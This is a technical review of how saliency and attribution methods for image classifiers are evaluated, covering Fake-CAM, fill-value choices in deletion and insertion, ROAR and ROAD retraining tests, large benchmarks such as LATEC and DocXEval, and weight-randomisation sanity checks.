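To show how easily a useless map can win, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built Fake-CAM. It highlights the whole image except the top-left corner, whatever the photograph or class. They compared it with real methods on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The results for VGG-16 were:

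| Map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher) | Deletion (lower) | Insertion (higher) | ADCC (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 | 53.52 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 | 81.66 |

Masking a photograph with Fake-CAM barely changes it, so the model's output hardly falls. A map can therefore score better on Average Drop by highlighting more of the image, even if the extra pixels are irrelevant. The tiny change Fake-CAM makes raises the output almost as often as it lowers it, which explains its Average Increase near 50.

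Poppi and colleagues say that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both Average Drop and Average Increase for all six networks they tested. Their results support this for Average Drop, but Score-CAM had a higher Average Increase on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. Fake-CAM does score poorly on Deletion. Insertion is less reliable, since Fake-CAM scores much better than Grad-CAM on VGG-16. Nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels have the same value, so their insertion order depends mostly on how the software breaks ties.

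Their replacement, ADCC, combines Average Drop with two other measures, all expressed as fractions:

$$\text{ADCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Average Drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

Coherency is the correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, between a method's map and the map it produces for the masked image. Complexity measures how much of the image the map highlights. ADCC is a harmonic mean of three terms, so one very low term pulls the whole score down. Score-CAM's terms are 0.94, 0.80 and 0.74, which give an ADCC of 0.82. Fake-CAM highlights almost everything, so its middle term and its ADCC are both practically 0.

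ADCC fixes this problem but has others. Its coherency term is highest for a map that never changes, as the paper acknowledges. For example, a map could highlight the same central square, covering 40 per cent of the image, in every photograph. If its Average Drop were 30 per cent, its ADCC would be 0.73, well above Grad-CAM's 0.54 on VGG-16. ADCC also penalises a faithful map if the model uses evidence from the whole photograph. On ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM narrowly beat Score-CAM on ADCC despite a worse Average Drop (28.06 against 7.20), because Grad-CAM's maps covered less of the image.

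### The fill value changes the winner

The deletion metric detects Fake-CAM, but its ranking of serious methods depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the deleted pixels with noise, single colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and patterns that preserve part of the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking changed substantially from one replacement to another, and was similarly unstable on a vision transformer.

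The cause is visible even in a linear model. With a black fill, removing pixel $i$ lowers the score by $w_ix_i$, so the best removal order runs from the largest $w_ix_i$ to the smallest. Gradient times input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients with a black reference all produce this order. RISE does too, because its score for each pixel is half of $w_ix_i$ plus a constant shared by all pixels.

If the test adds random noise $\xi$ to a pixel instead of blackening it, the pixel changes from $x_i$ to $x_i+\xi$ and the score changes by $w_i\xi$. The best order then depends only on the weights, not on the pixels' original values. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad return these weights, and Picard and colleagues conclude that both methods are optimal when the noise is uniform between 0 and 1.

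That conclusion has the order backwards. Noise between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, so adding it raises the score by $w_i/2$ on average, and the lowest deletion score comes from altering the pixels with the smallest weights first. The plain gradient is optimal if the noise runs from −1 to 0. For the three-patch image, the expected deletion scores are:

| Removal order | Black fill | Added noise from 0 to 1 | Added noise from −1 to 0 |
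|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | **2.33** | 10.83 | 7.17 |
| Plain gradient | 3.33 | 11.33 | **6.67** |
| Smallest weight first | 2.67 | **10.67** | 7.33 |

If anything, the error strengthens the paper's main point. A different method wins with each fill, even though the model and image stay the same. A black fill tests how much a pixel contributed compared with black, while added noise tests how sensitive the model is to changes in the pixel. Researchers can therefore favour their own method, even unintentionally, by choosing a fill that suits it.

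### Why insertion looks more stable

Insertion rankings changed much less when Picard and colleagues tried 11 fills on the ResNet-50. They argue that this stability is misleading. They measured how far each partly restored image's network activations were from those of the nearest training image. On average, 80 per cent of a method's insertion score came from images that were out of distribution by this measure. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

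Insertion begins with an image of pure fill, which is unlike any image the model was trained on. The best-scoring methods take the fewest steps to restore enough of the photograph for it to resemble the training images. The same methods may do this well whatever the fill, so the ranking could stay stable even if it doesn't measure faithfulness. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

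An obvious fix is to find a better fill, one that removes the information in a region without making the image unlike those the model was trained on. None of the standard fills did both well, and some models even assigned a confident label to an image made entirely of fill. Generative models can fill the region realistically, but they may put back the evidence that was removed. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, a generative model will probably replace the removed snow with more snow.

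Picard and colleagues instead used optimisation to create a fill image that brings the activations in the model's last hidden layer close to zero. This fill removed more information than the standard ones while staying closer to the training data. But it has to be computed separately for each model, and the optimisation may not find the best image. Blücher and colleagues had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more consistent ranking, but when Picard and colleagues tested this with a wider range of fills, the result still depended on the fill.

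### Do different scores agree?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, used methods from psychological testing to test whether the scores were consistent. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and compared four attribution methods with an edge detector that ignores the network. They removed pixels either most important first or least important first. If a map is good, the network's confidence should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second.

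The two orders gave roughly opposite rankings. When the most important pixels were replaced first, either gradient times input or SHAP did best, depending on whether the fill was the average colour or random colours. When the least important pixels were replaced first, the edge detector and Deep Taylor Decomposition did best and gradient times input came last. Both give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these areas with the average colour removes little information. A test that ranks an edge detector near the top measures something other than faithfulness to the network.

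Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether a score ranked the methods in the same order on different images. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector, whose consistent rank had inflated it. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The method with the best average score can therefore be a poor choice for a particular image.

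A third score measures how well each pixel's attribution correlates with the effect of altering that pixel alone. It had little relation to the deletion score, with correlations between the two ranging from 0.00 to 0.34 across the four methods and the edge detector. The study covers only one small network and is presented as proof that the scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

Even a reliable test may measure the wrong thing, as Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) point out in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, where they apply similar checks to their own scores. Average Drop, for example, would very consistently rank Fake-CAM first.

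### Retraining the model

Scores based on altered images can be unreliable partly because the model has never seen images like them. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) found that masking random pixels reduced VGG-16's accuracy faster than masking the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. By this test, random scores explain the network better than Grad-CAM does. A more likely explanation for the faster drop is that scattered holes disrupt textures all over the photograph, while Grad-CAM's order removes one smooth region at a time.

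*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tries to avoid this problem with ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the map. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed.

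Their control experiment shows why retraining matters. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A network trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the fall therefore came from the images being unlike those the original network was trained on, rather than from the loss of information.

In the ROAR tests, three popular methods (the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than random scores at finding informative pixels, and SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better: VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean, and SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each map before averaging. No paper had described SmoothGrad-Squared, but it was the default in SmoothGrad's public code, so researchers who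 thought they were testing the published formula may have been testing this variant.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different network from the one being explained, and that removing a feature has no effect if another feature carries the same information. They argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. But pixels can be informative about the label even if the original model ignores them.

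*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that discarding information about the model can improve an explanation's ROAR score. In a simple example, images have two pixels, and the label always equals the first pixel while the second is random. A faithful map gives the top rank to whichever pixel the model uses. A map that always gives the top rank to the first pixel contains no information about the model, but it gets a better ROAR score because ROAR then always removes the pixel that determines the label.

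They then tested whether something similar happens with real images. Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, because the blur uses nothing except the map. Yet across three datasets, blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although some of the differences were small. This is probably because blurred maps remove solid regions, which a retrained network can't fill in from neighbouring pixels. They also removed half the pixels from each image in a dataset of bird photographs, without using the model to choose which ones. Retrained networks reached 71 per cent accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28 per cent if they formed one random rectangle.

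*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already raised the possibility of this bias. Its method scored slightly worse than Grad-CAM on ROAR, and smoothing the maps removed the difference.

### When the hole gives away the answer

Retraining can also make a good map look bad. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Removing the pixels that a good map marks as important removes the object, but leaves a hole where it was. The retrained network can use the hole's position to answer correctly, so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a poor score.

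Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the shapes of the removed regions, with no pixel values. When one variant of Integrated Gradients selected the regions, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on complete images.

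Their remedy, called ROAD (remove and debias), makes the holes hard to see. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, counting direct neighbours twice as much as diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. If some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together. This fill made the rankings from the two removal orders agree much more, raising their rank correlation from about 0 to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. With the fill, retraining made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD skips it and takes less than 1 per cent of ROAR's computing time.

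ROAD takes less compute than ROAR and is more consistent, but it still tends to give smooth maps better scores. Blurring the maps improved the ROAD score in 78 of the 81 comparisons by Song and colleagues. Filling a hole from its surroundings can also leave evidence in place, as with the husky in the snow. The eight methods in Rong and colleagues' experiment were all versions of Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, so the improvement in consistency might differ for a more varied set.

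*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) prevents the shape of the deleted region from leaking the class by choosing which patches to delete independently of the image, its label and the attribution map. It deletes patches in the same way during training and testing, and checks whether the deleted patches' attributions have a larger sum when the model's output falls further. However, the evaluation applies to a model trained to handle missing patches, and such a model may use different evidence from an ordinary one.

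### Comparing maps with human outlines

Some scores measure how well the map matches an outline a person has drawn around the object, without altering the image. This usually requires a threshold above which a pixel counts as highlighted. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions. The score was the area shared by the highlighted region and the lesion, divided by the total area they cover together. LIME scored 0.157 at thresholds of both 0.3 and 0.7, because it gives whole patches the same value. It still moved from fourth place at 0.3 to first at 0.7, because the other methods' scores fell as the threshold rose.

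Aksoy proposes scoring each method by the area under the curve of its scores at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. XRAI came first with 0.184 and LIME second with 0.141. This measure prevents anyone from picking a convenient threshold, although counting every threshold equally is also a choice. The paper reports that LIME's new score is 10 per cent lower than its single-threshold score, but this is only because the thresholds span a range of 0.9 and the calculation doesn't divide by it. A constant score of 0.157 therefore becomes 0.141. All seven methods lose the same 10 per cent, so their ranking doesn't change.

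A larger problem is that overlap with an outline measures how plausible an explanation looks, not how faithful it is to the model. Wang and Wang showed this with a linear classifier for handwritten digits, where they could read each pixel's exact contribution from the weights. These contributions scored 100 per cent on the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-ranked pixel lies on the object. They then changed the weights for a pixel in the top-left corner so that it added the same large amount to every digit's score. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 79.51 per cent, but the Pointing Game score fell to 0, even though the explanation was still exactly right.

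### Training a method on the score

Researchers who accept insertion and deletion as measures of faithfulness can train a method to maximise them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this with Ra-NEM, which adds a second network that takes the classifier's internal activations as input and produces a map. At each training step, Ra-NEM picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and replaces the others with black, blur or noise. The second network learns to choose pixels that keep the probability of the original label high, while the classifier stays unchanged.

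Ra-NEM had the highest average insertion-minus-deletion score across 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, 0.494 compared with 0.422 for RISE. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG-16. After training, it is also fast because it needs only one forward pass through each network.

Møller and colleagues argue that optimising the score directly is principled, provided that the score measures something desirable. This is reasonable, but because Ra-NEM was trained to optimise the score, its high score shows mainly that the training worked and can't also be evidence that the maps are faithful. Older methods weren't trained on the score, so their lower scores don't show that they describe the classifier less accurately.

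Results on other measures would be stronger evidence, but most of those in the paper are closely related to the target. Ra-NEM still outperformed RISE and Integrated Gradients on one classifier when the fill was black, blur or noise, but it had trained with all three fills. It also changed the label by blacking out the smallest share of the image, but this is another deletion test. The weight-randomisation test is more independent. Ra-NEM passed it, with a correlation of 0.051 between its maps before and after randomisation, but so did Integrated Gradients, with 0.016. A test with planted features, where the right answer is known, would be more informative.

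A method and a score can also overlap without any training. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) says that Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound on deletion and insertion, because it measures the effect of setting features to zero, as the scores do. To make its evaluation more robust, the paper tracks how often the predicted label changes instead of how far its probability falls, and it notes that the upper bound may be weaker under this measure. Value Zeroing does have an advantage, but "upper bound" is too strong when features interact. In the example with the ears, zeroing one ear at a time gives both ears a score of 0, the same as an irrelevant patch of lawn, so even this method can rank features in a bad order.

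Ra-NEM's training target also covers only half of what the usual scores measure. Møller and colleagues treat insertion and deletion as equivalent, but their deletion formula removes the least important pixels first, which is insertion in reverse. The standard deletion score removes the most important pixels first, so the best order for it can differ. For example, a classifier might give "dog" a score of 0.6 for a collar alone, and 1 whenever an ear and the tail are both visible. For a photograph with all three, the best insertion order starts with the collar, and the score goes from 0 to 0.6, 0.6 and 1. But removing the collar from the complete photograph leaves the score at 1, so the best deletion order starts with the ear or the tail, and no map can be optimal for both scores.

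## Do newer methods beat older ones in large comparisons?

Researchers who propose an attribution method choose how to score it and which older methods to compare it with, so large comparisons by researchers who aren't proposing a method should be better evidence. These comparisons can also show whether attribution methods have improved over time, because they test old and new ones under the same conditions.

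### Seventeen methods and twenty scores

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called LATEC from 17 attribution methods and 20 scores. Eleven scores measure faithfulness, six measure robustness (how little a map changes when the input changes slightly) and three measure complexity (how widely a map spreads its attributions). The data are ordinary images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which describe a shape as a set of points in space. The benchmark uses three datasets of each type, with two convolutional networks and one transformer for each dataset. Some methods don't run on every network, which leaves 7,560 combinations of method, score, dataset and network, each evaluated on 50 inputs.

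The scores have different units, so Klein and colleagues converted them to ranks. For each score, they took each method's median result on each dataset and network, averaged the medians within one type of data, and ranked the methods by these averages. They then ordered the methods by average rank across the scores. They also report the spread of each method's ranks, since a method that always comes eighth has the same average as one that alternates between first and fifteenth.

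To find out whether the scores agreed more than expected by chance, they used Levene's test, which compares variances. If 14 methods are ranked at random, the variance of one method's rank is $(14^2-1)/12 = 16.25$, a standard deviation of about 4. They tested whether the ranks that different scores gave a method were significantly less spread out than this. For images, the ranks usually were for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27 per cent of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT. The three complexity scores, which almost always agree, raise even that figure. On faithfulness alone, the ranks of occlusion were never significantly less spread out than random ones. However, the test has little power with only six or eleven scores, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that the ranks were random.

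Because the scores rank methods differently, a study that used only one of them could have called LRP the best method or one of the worst. On images, LRP came first on sufficiency, which checks whether inputs with similar maps get the same label, but between 11th and 16th on the other ten faithfulness scores. The same is true of a version of LRP that filters a transformer's attention, which came last on sufficiency but first on three other scores, including ROAD. Sufficiency is a poor choice for ImageNet, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge, because 50 photographs from 1,000 classes rarely include several with the same label.

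### The method that came out on top

None of the 18 earlier studies that Klein and colleagues reviewed had tested Expected Gradients, but it ranked first for faithfulness on images with both kinds of network. On point clouds with convolutional networks, it came last of 11 for faithfulness and tenth for robustness, so Klein and colleagues' claim that it was consistently among the top methods on both measures is too strong.

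Expected Gradients' robustness result on images also depends on how the scores are counted. It came first on three of the six robustness scores, but those three are close variants of one another. It came sixth, seventh and ninth on the others. Counting the three variants as one score would keep it in first place but cut its lead in average rank over the next method from 1.3 to 0.6.

Some of the low ranks reflect the settings more than the methods. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked near the bottom on images, but each estimated scores for about 200 patches from only 10 altered copies of an image. Klein and colleagues tested different settings for some of the highest-ranked methods, but not for these two.

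They also compared every pair of methods using the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test on the methods' ranks across the scores, but warn that this test has limited power. For complexity, each method has only three ranks, so the smallest p-value possible in an exact two-sided test is 0.1, and no difference could be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

### Does publication date predict rank?

Klein and colleagues published ranks for the methods but didn't compare rank with date. The table gives the rank correlation between the year a method first appeared and its faithfulness rank, calculated from their results. A positive number means that newer methods did better.

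| Network | Images | Volumes | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.56 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Transformer | 0.55 | 0.18 | −0.24 |

Newer methods tended to rank higher on images. With so few methods, a single one can noticeably change the result. For example, removing Expected Gradients lowers the two image correlations to 0.45 and 0.50. All 17 methods appeared between 2013 and 2020, so the correlations don't show whether methods have improved since 2020.

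A more direct test is to compare each variant with the method it modifies. Each cell below gives the newer method's faithfulness rank, then the older method's. The rankings include 14 methods for convolutional networks and 17 for transformers, except on point clouds, where they include 11 and 14.

| Newer and older method | Images, convolutional | Images, transformer | Volumes, convolutional | Volumes, transformer | Points, convolutional | Points, transformer |
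|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients, Integrated Gradients | 1, 6 | 1, 6.5 | 5.5, 1 | 1, 2 | 11, 5 | 7, 6 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP, DeepLIFT | 2, 7 | 3, 11.5 | 4, 2.5 | 6.5, 4 | 9, 2.5 | 8.5, 4.5 |
| KernelSHAP, LIME | 13, 14 | 15, 16.5 | 9.5, 9.5 | 14, 15 | 7, 2.5 | 4.5, 2 |
| Grad-CAM++, Grad-CAM | 4, 3 | 14, 9.5 | 13, 14 | 16.5, 16.5 | – | – |
| Score-CAM, Grad-CAM | 5, 3 | 6.5, 9.5 | 8, 14 | 11, 16.5 | – | – |

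The newer method ranks higher in 12 of the 26 comparisons, lower in 12, and ties in two. It ranks higher in seven of the ten comparisons on images but lower in all six on point clouds. Researchers develop most of these methods on images, so the variants may be adapted to that kind of data.

The first two rows are the best evidence that a small change can help. Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP each average an older method over several reference inputs, and on images each ranks at least five places above the method it modifies. Since the same change helped two different methods, the averaging is probably responsible. On point clouds, averaging made both methods worse. This may be because several of the scores remove a point by moving it to the centre of the shape, which is also the zero reference that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT use for point clouds.

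Averaging over noise was less successful. Klein and colleagues added SmoothGrad and VarGrad to five high-ranking methods and found no substantial gain in faithfulness or robustness. For gradient times input, for example, the average faithfulness score was 0.391 without either, 0.398 with SmoothGrad and 0.356 with VarGrad. DeepLIFT's average changed most, falling from 0.422 to 0.345 with SmoothGrad, but about 70 per cent of that fall came from a single score. Hooker and colleagues had found that VarGrad did far better than single maps in their retraining test, so its advantage seems to depend on how researchers measure it.

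### Vision transformers in August 2026

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on the same 1,000 photographs, using a ResNet-50 and seven transformers of different designs. The only method from after 2020 is AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules for attention layers. It ran on only one of the eight networks, where it came fourth of 13 at locating objects and seventh on the faithfulness estimate, one of the benchmark's two faithfulness scores.

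For the 11 methods that ran on every network, they used the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed more than chance would allow. Where they did, a second test gave the smallest difference between two average ranks that counts as significant:

$$\text{CD}=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

With $k=11$ methods, $N=8$ networks and $q\approx3.22$, the critical difference is 5.34 ranks, about half the length of the ranking. Reducing it to 2 would take 57 networks.

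| Score | Corrected p-value | Best method (average rank) | Significantly worse than the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game (location of the peak) | 0.0007 | SmoothGrad (2.94) | gradient saliency, gradient times input |
| Max-Sensitivity (robustness) | 0.0003 | RISE (2.50) | GradientSHAP, LIME |
| Sparseness | below 0.0001 | LIME (1.12) | gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, occlusion, RISE |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.055 | – | – |
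| Faithfulness correlation | 1.0 | – | – |

The benchmark found no statistically significant difference between any of the methods, old or new, on either faithfulness score. Nishankar and colleagues consider the faithfulness estimate inconclusive because eight networks may be too few to detect a difference. The other score, the faithfulness correlation, compares the attributions of randomly chosen pixels with the drop in output when those pixels are altered. Its average was close to zero for every method.

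The set-up may partly explain that. Each step altered only 224 of a photograph's 50,176 pixels. Before scoring, the benchmark also replaced all attributions with their absolute values, which discards the difference between evidence for and against a class. For the neuron $\text{ReLU}(2a-b)$ at $(1,1)$, gradient times input gives $(2,-1)$, correctly indicating that removing $b$ raises the output. The absolute values $(2,1)$ wrongly indicate that removing $b$ lowers the output.

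SmoothGrad, the newer method, significantly beat gradient saliency, but only at locating objects. The Pointing Game counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel falls in a rectangle around the object, which a random pixel does about 60 per cent of the time. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of the attribution inside the object's exact outline. By this measure, SmoothGrad led gradient saliency by only 0.46 to 0.44 on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM had a perfect Pointing Game score on one transformer, Swin-B, but scored just 0.51 on the stricter measure.

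Grad-CAM++ again failed to improve on Grad-CAM. Its share inside the outline was lower on seven of the eight networks, and on the standard vision transformer its maps were about nine times less stable. The extreme coefficients that Lerma and Lucas found may be the reason. These coefficients do little harm when feature maps have no negative values, but a transformer's feature maps have some.

GradientSHAP is another name for Expected Gradients, so LATEC's most robust method on images is one of the two significantly worse methods here. The studies agree more than this suggests, because on Max-Sensitivity, one of LATEC's six robustness scores, Integrated Gradients came first on images and Expected Gradients came seventh. Integrated Gradients was also the more stable of the two on seven of the eight networks in the newer benchmark. A paper could therefore report that averaging over references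 makes maps more or less robust, depending on which robustness score it used.

### Documents in October 2026

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on four networks that read documents such as forms, receipts and letters, using eight datasets and 17 scores. Occlusion, one of the oldest methods, did best overall. Raw attention and Integrated Gradients also did well, while gradient saliency, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and DeepLIFT ranked low on most scores. Integrated Gradients was in the top four for faithfulness and GradientSHAP was not, whereas GradientSHAP ranked higher of the two on images in LATEC.

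Many of the differences were not statistically significant. Saifullah and colleagues used the Friedman test and then compared pairs of methods with Wilcoxon tests, corrected for the number of comparisons. KernelSHAP ranked above Integrated Gradients on completeness, for example, but the difference was not significant. On two of the faithfulness scores, monotonicity and infidelity, all or nearly all the methods were statistically indistinguishable. Monotonicity is 1 if the network's output rises at every step as features are added and 0 otherwise, so one small dip makes it 0, and most results were 0. Saifullah and colleagues judged both scores unsuitable for these networks.

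Occlusion did well partly because of how the methods were scored. One of the faithfulness scores removes each word or image patch in turn and correlates the change in output with the attributions. Feature ablation, a close relative of occlusion, computes its attributions by replacing the same words and patches with the same fill values, so the method and the score are practically the same calculation. Feature ablation and occlusion both did far better on this score than the other methods. Klein and colleagues found a similar overlap between occlusion and a score that perturbs whole regions.

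Occlusion ranked much lower in LATEC, at 13th of 17 for faithfulness on images with transformers. This may be because the two studies scored pieces of different sizes. LATEC hid squares of 50 by 50 pixels to produce the occlusion maps, but several of its scores remove individual pixels or small groups of them, which puts coarse maps at a disadvantage. Saifullah and colleagues first added up every method's attributions over whole words and patches, so they compared coarse and fine maps at the same scale. Their approach seems fairer if users will read the explanation in words and patches.

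### Do rankings carry over to other data and networks?

Researchers also disagree about whether a ranking from one study applies to other problems. In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) tested a large set of methods on eight image datasets of different sizes. The results varied significantly between datasets, even on the weight-randomisation test. On some datasets, DeepSHAP (which LATEC calls DeepLIFT SHAP) did no better than DeepLIFT, which takes less computation. Gevaert and colleagues recommend recomputing the scores for each new use.

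Klein and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that rankings typically generalise well across datasets and networks if the type of data stays the same. They averaged each method's rank across scores, which may explain much of the difference. When scores disagree, a method's average rank moves towards the middle. If this happens on every dataset, the average rankings look alike even though the individual scores would have ranked different methods first. Their three image datasets also varied less in size than the eight in the other study.

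The newest evidence on networks supports the more cautious view. Nishankar and colleagues found that the correlation between Pointing Game rankings averaged 0.35 across all pairs of their eight networks. It was only 0.17 between the ResNet-50 and one of the transformers that use a simplified form of attention. Grad-CAM was the best or joint best method on five of the eight networks and the worst on that transformer. A new method could therefore easily beat Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 and lose to it on another network, or the reverse.

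### When methods disagree about the same prediction

These rankings compare average performance, but a user usually has several explanations of a single prediction. Krishna and colleagues found low correlations between such explanations. For the document networks, Saifullah and colleagues took the top tenth of the features in each explanation and counted how many belonged to the page image, the text, and the word positions. In one network that sorts scanned pages into types such as letters and budgets, raw attention put up to 80 per cent of these features in the image, while Integrated Gradients put most of the weight on the text. The two methods would therefore give a user opposite answers about whether the network relies mainly on the image or the text.

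The two methods measure different things, so both results could be accurate. Raw attention records how strongly one part of the network draws on each patch or word. Integrated Gradients measures contributions to the output, and it scores a word's text separately from its position. It often gave a word's text a large positive score and its position a large negative one. If the two scores are 3 and −3, the word has no net effect, but its text can still rank among the most important features.

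The marginal and conditional Shapley values for the loan applicant also disagreed, though neither contained a mistake. Disagreement is therefore poor evidence that an existing method is wrong or that a new one is original. SmoothGrad can give a different map with a different noise width, and so can KernelSHAP with a different random sample, but neither change makes a new method. To learn anything from a disagreement, researchers first have to give both methods the same reference input, the same features and enough samples. Any remaining difference must then come from the calculation.

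Agreement between methods can also be misleading. In LATEC, the rankings of Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT were strongly correlated across the different tests. Klein and colleagues found this interesting because the three methods use different mathematics. But their formulas are closely related, and LATEC gave both Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT the zero reference that gradient times input uses implicitly, so their agreement is closer to one result counted three times than to three independent confirmations. By contrast, the rankings of Expected Gradients, KernelSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP were uncorrelated, although all three are said to approximate Shapley values.

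## Can a method be tested where the right answer is known?

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real network, but researchers can set up tests where they know at least part of the answer. They can destroy what a network has learned and check that the saliency map changes, plant a feature in the data that the network has to use, or build a model by hand so that they know how it works.

### Scrambling the weights or the labels

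If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they computed a map for a photograph with a trained classifier, then replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers in stages, starting with those nearest the output, until no trained weights remained. After each stage, they computed the map again and measured how similar it was to the original. With Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 stages.

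For the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. Neither method's map changed in the weight test, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled, and both closely resembled the output of an edge detector. Such maps can't help anyone debug a network, because they would look the same if the network were broken.

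With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the scores changed almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the image, so the image stays visible whatever the gradient is. For example, if an image that is half black (0) and half white (1) is multiplied by two unrelated sets of random numbers centred on 0, the rank correlation between the two products is 0. Discarding the signs raises it to 0.86, because every black pixel scores 0 both times. These methods can therefore pass or fail depending on whether researchers keep the signs. Sundararajan and Taly showed this for Integrated Gradients, according to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022).

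Passing the tests is a minimum requirement. A method would pass both tests without explaining anything if it seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and returned the random numbers as its map.

### Does the test measure the method or the task?

A map can also be correct even if it stays the same after the network's weights are scrambled. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A network with random weights may therefore still respond to the digit, and a correct map would then highlight the digit both before and after scrambling.

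Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks without this problem. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. Guided backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for the trained network and a random one. In another, they paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one. They conclude that the weight test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

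That conclusion is too generous to guided backpropagation. The maps were judged by eye, and the network had learned to ignore one of the two objects altogether. Explaining two different classes in the same photograph is harder, and Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed from one class to the other. The two-object experiments do show that failing the test on simple images isn't conclusive.

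Binder and colleagues give another reason why a faithful map may change little when the top layers are given random weights. The lower layers still extract the same features. If they don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful map gives the lake a score near 0 both before and after the change. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of neurons has activations ten times as large as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger effect on the next neuron only about 6 per cent of the time.

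ResNets also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should therefore have changed little, and the LRP map did change little.

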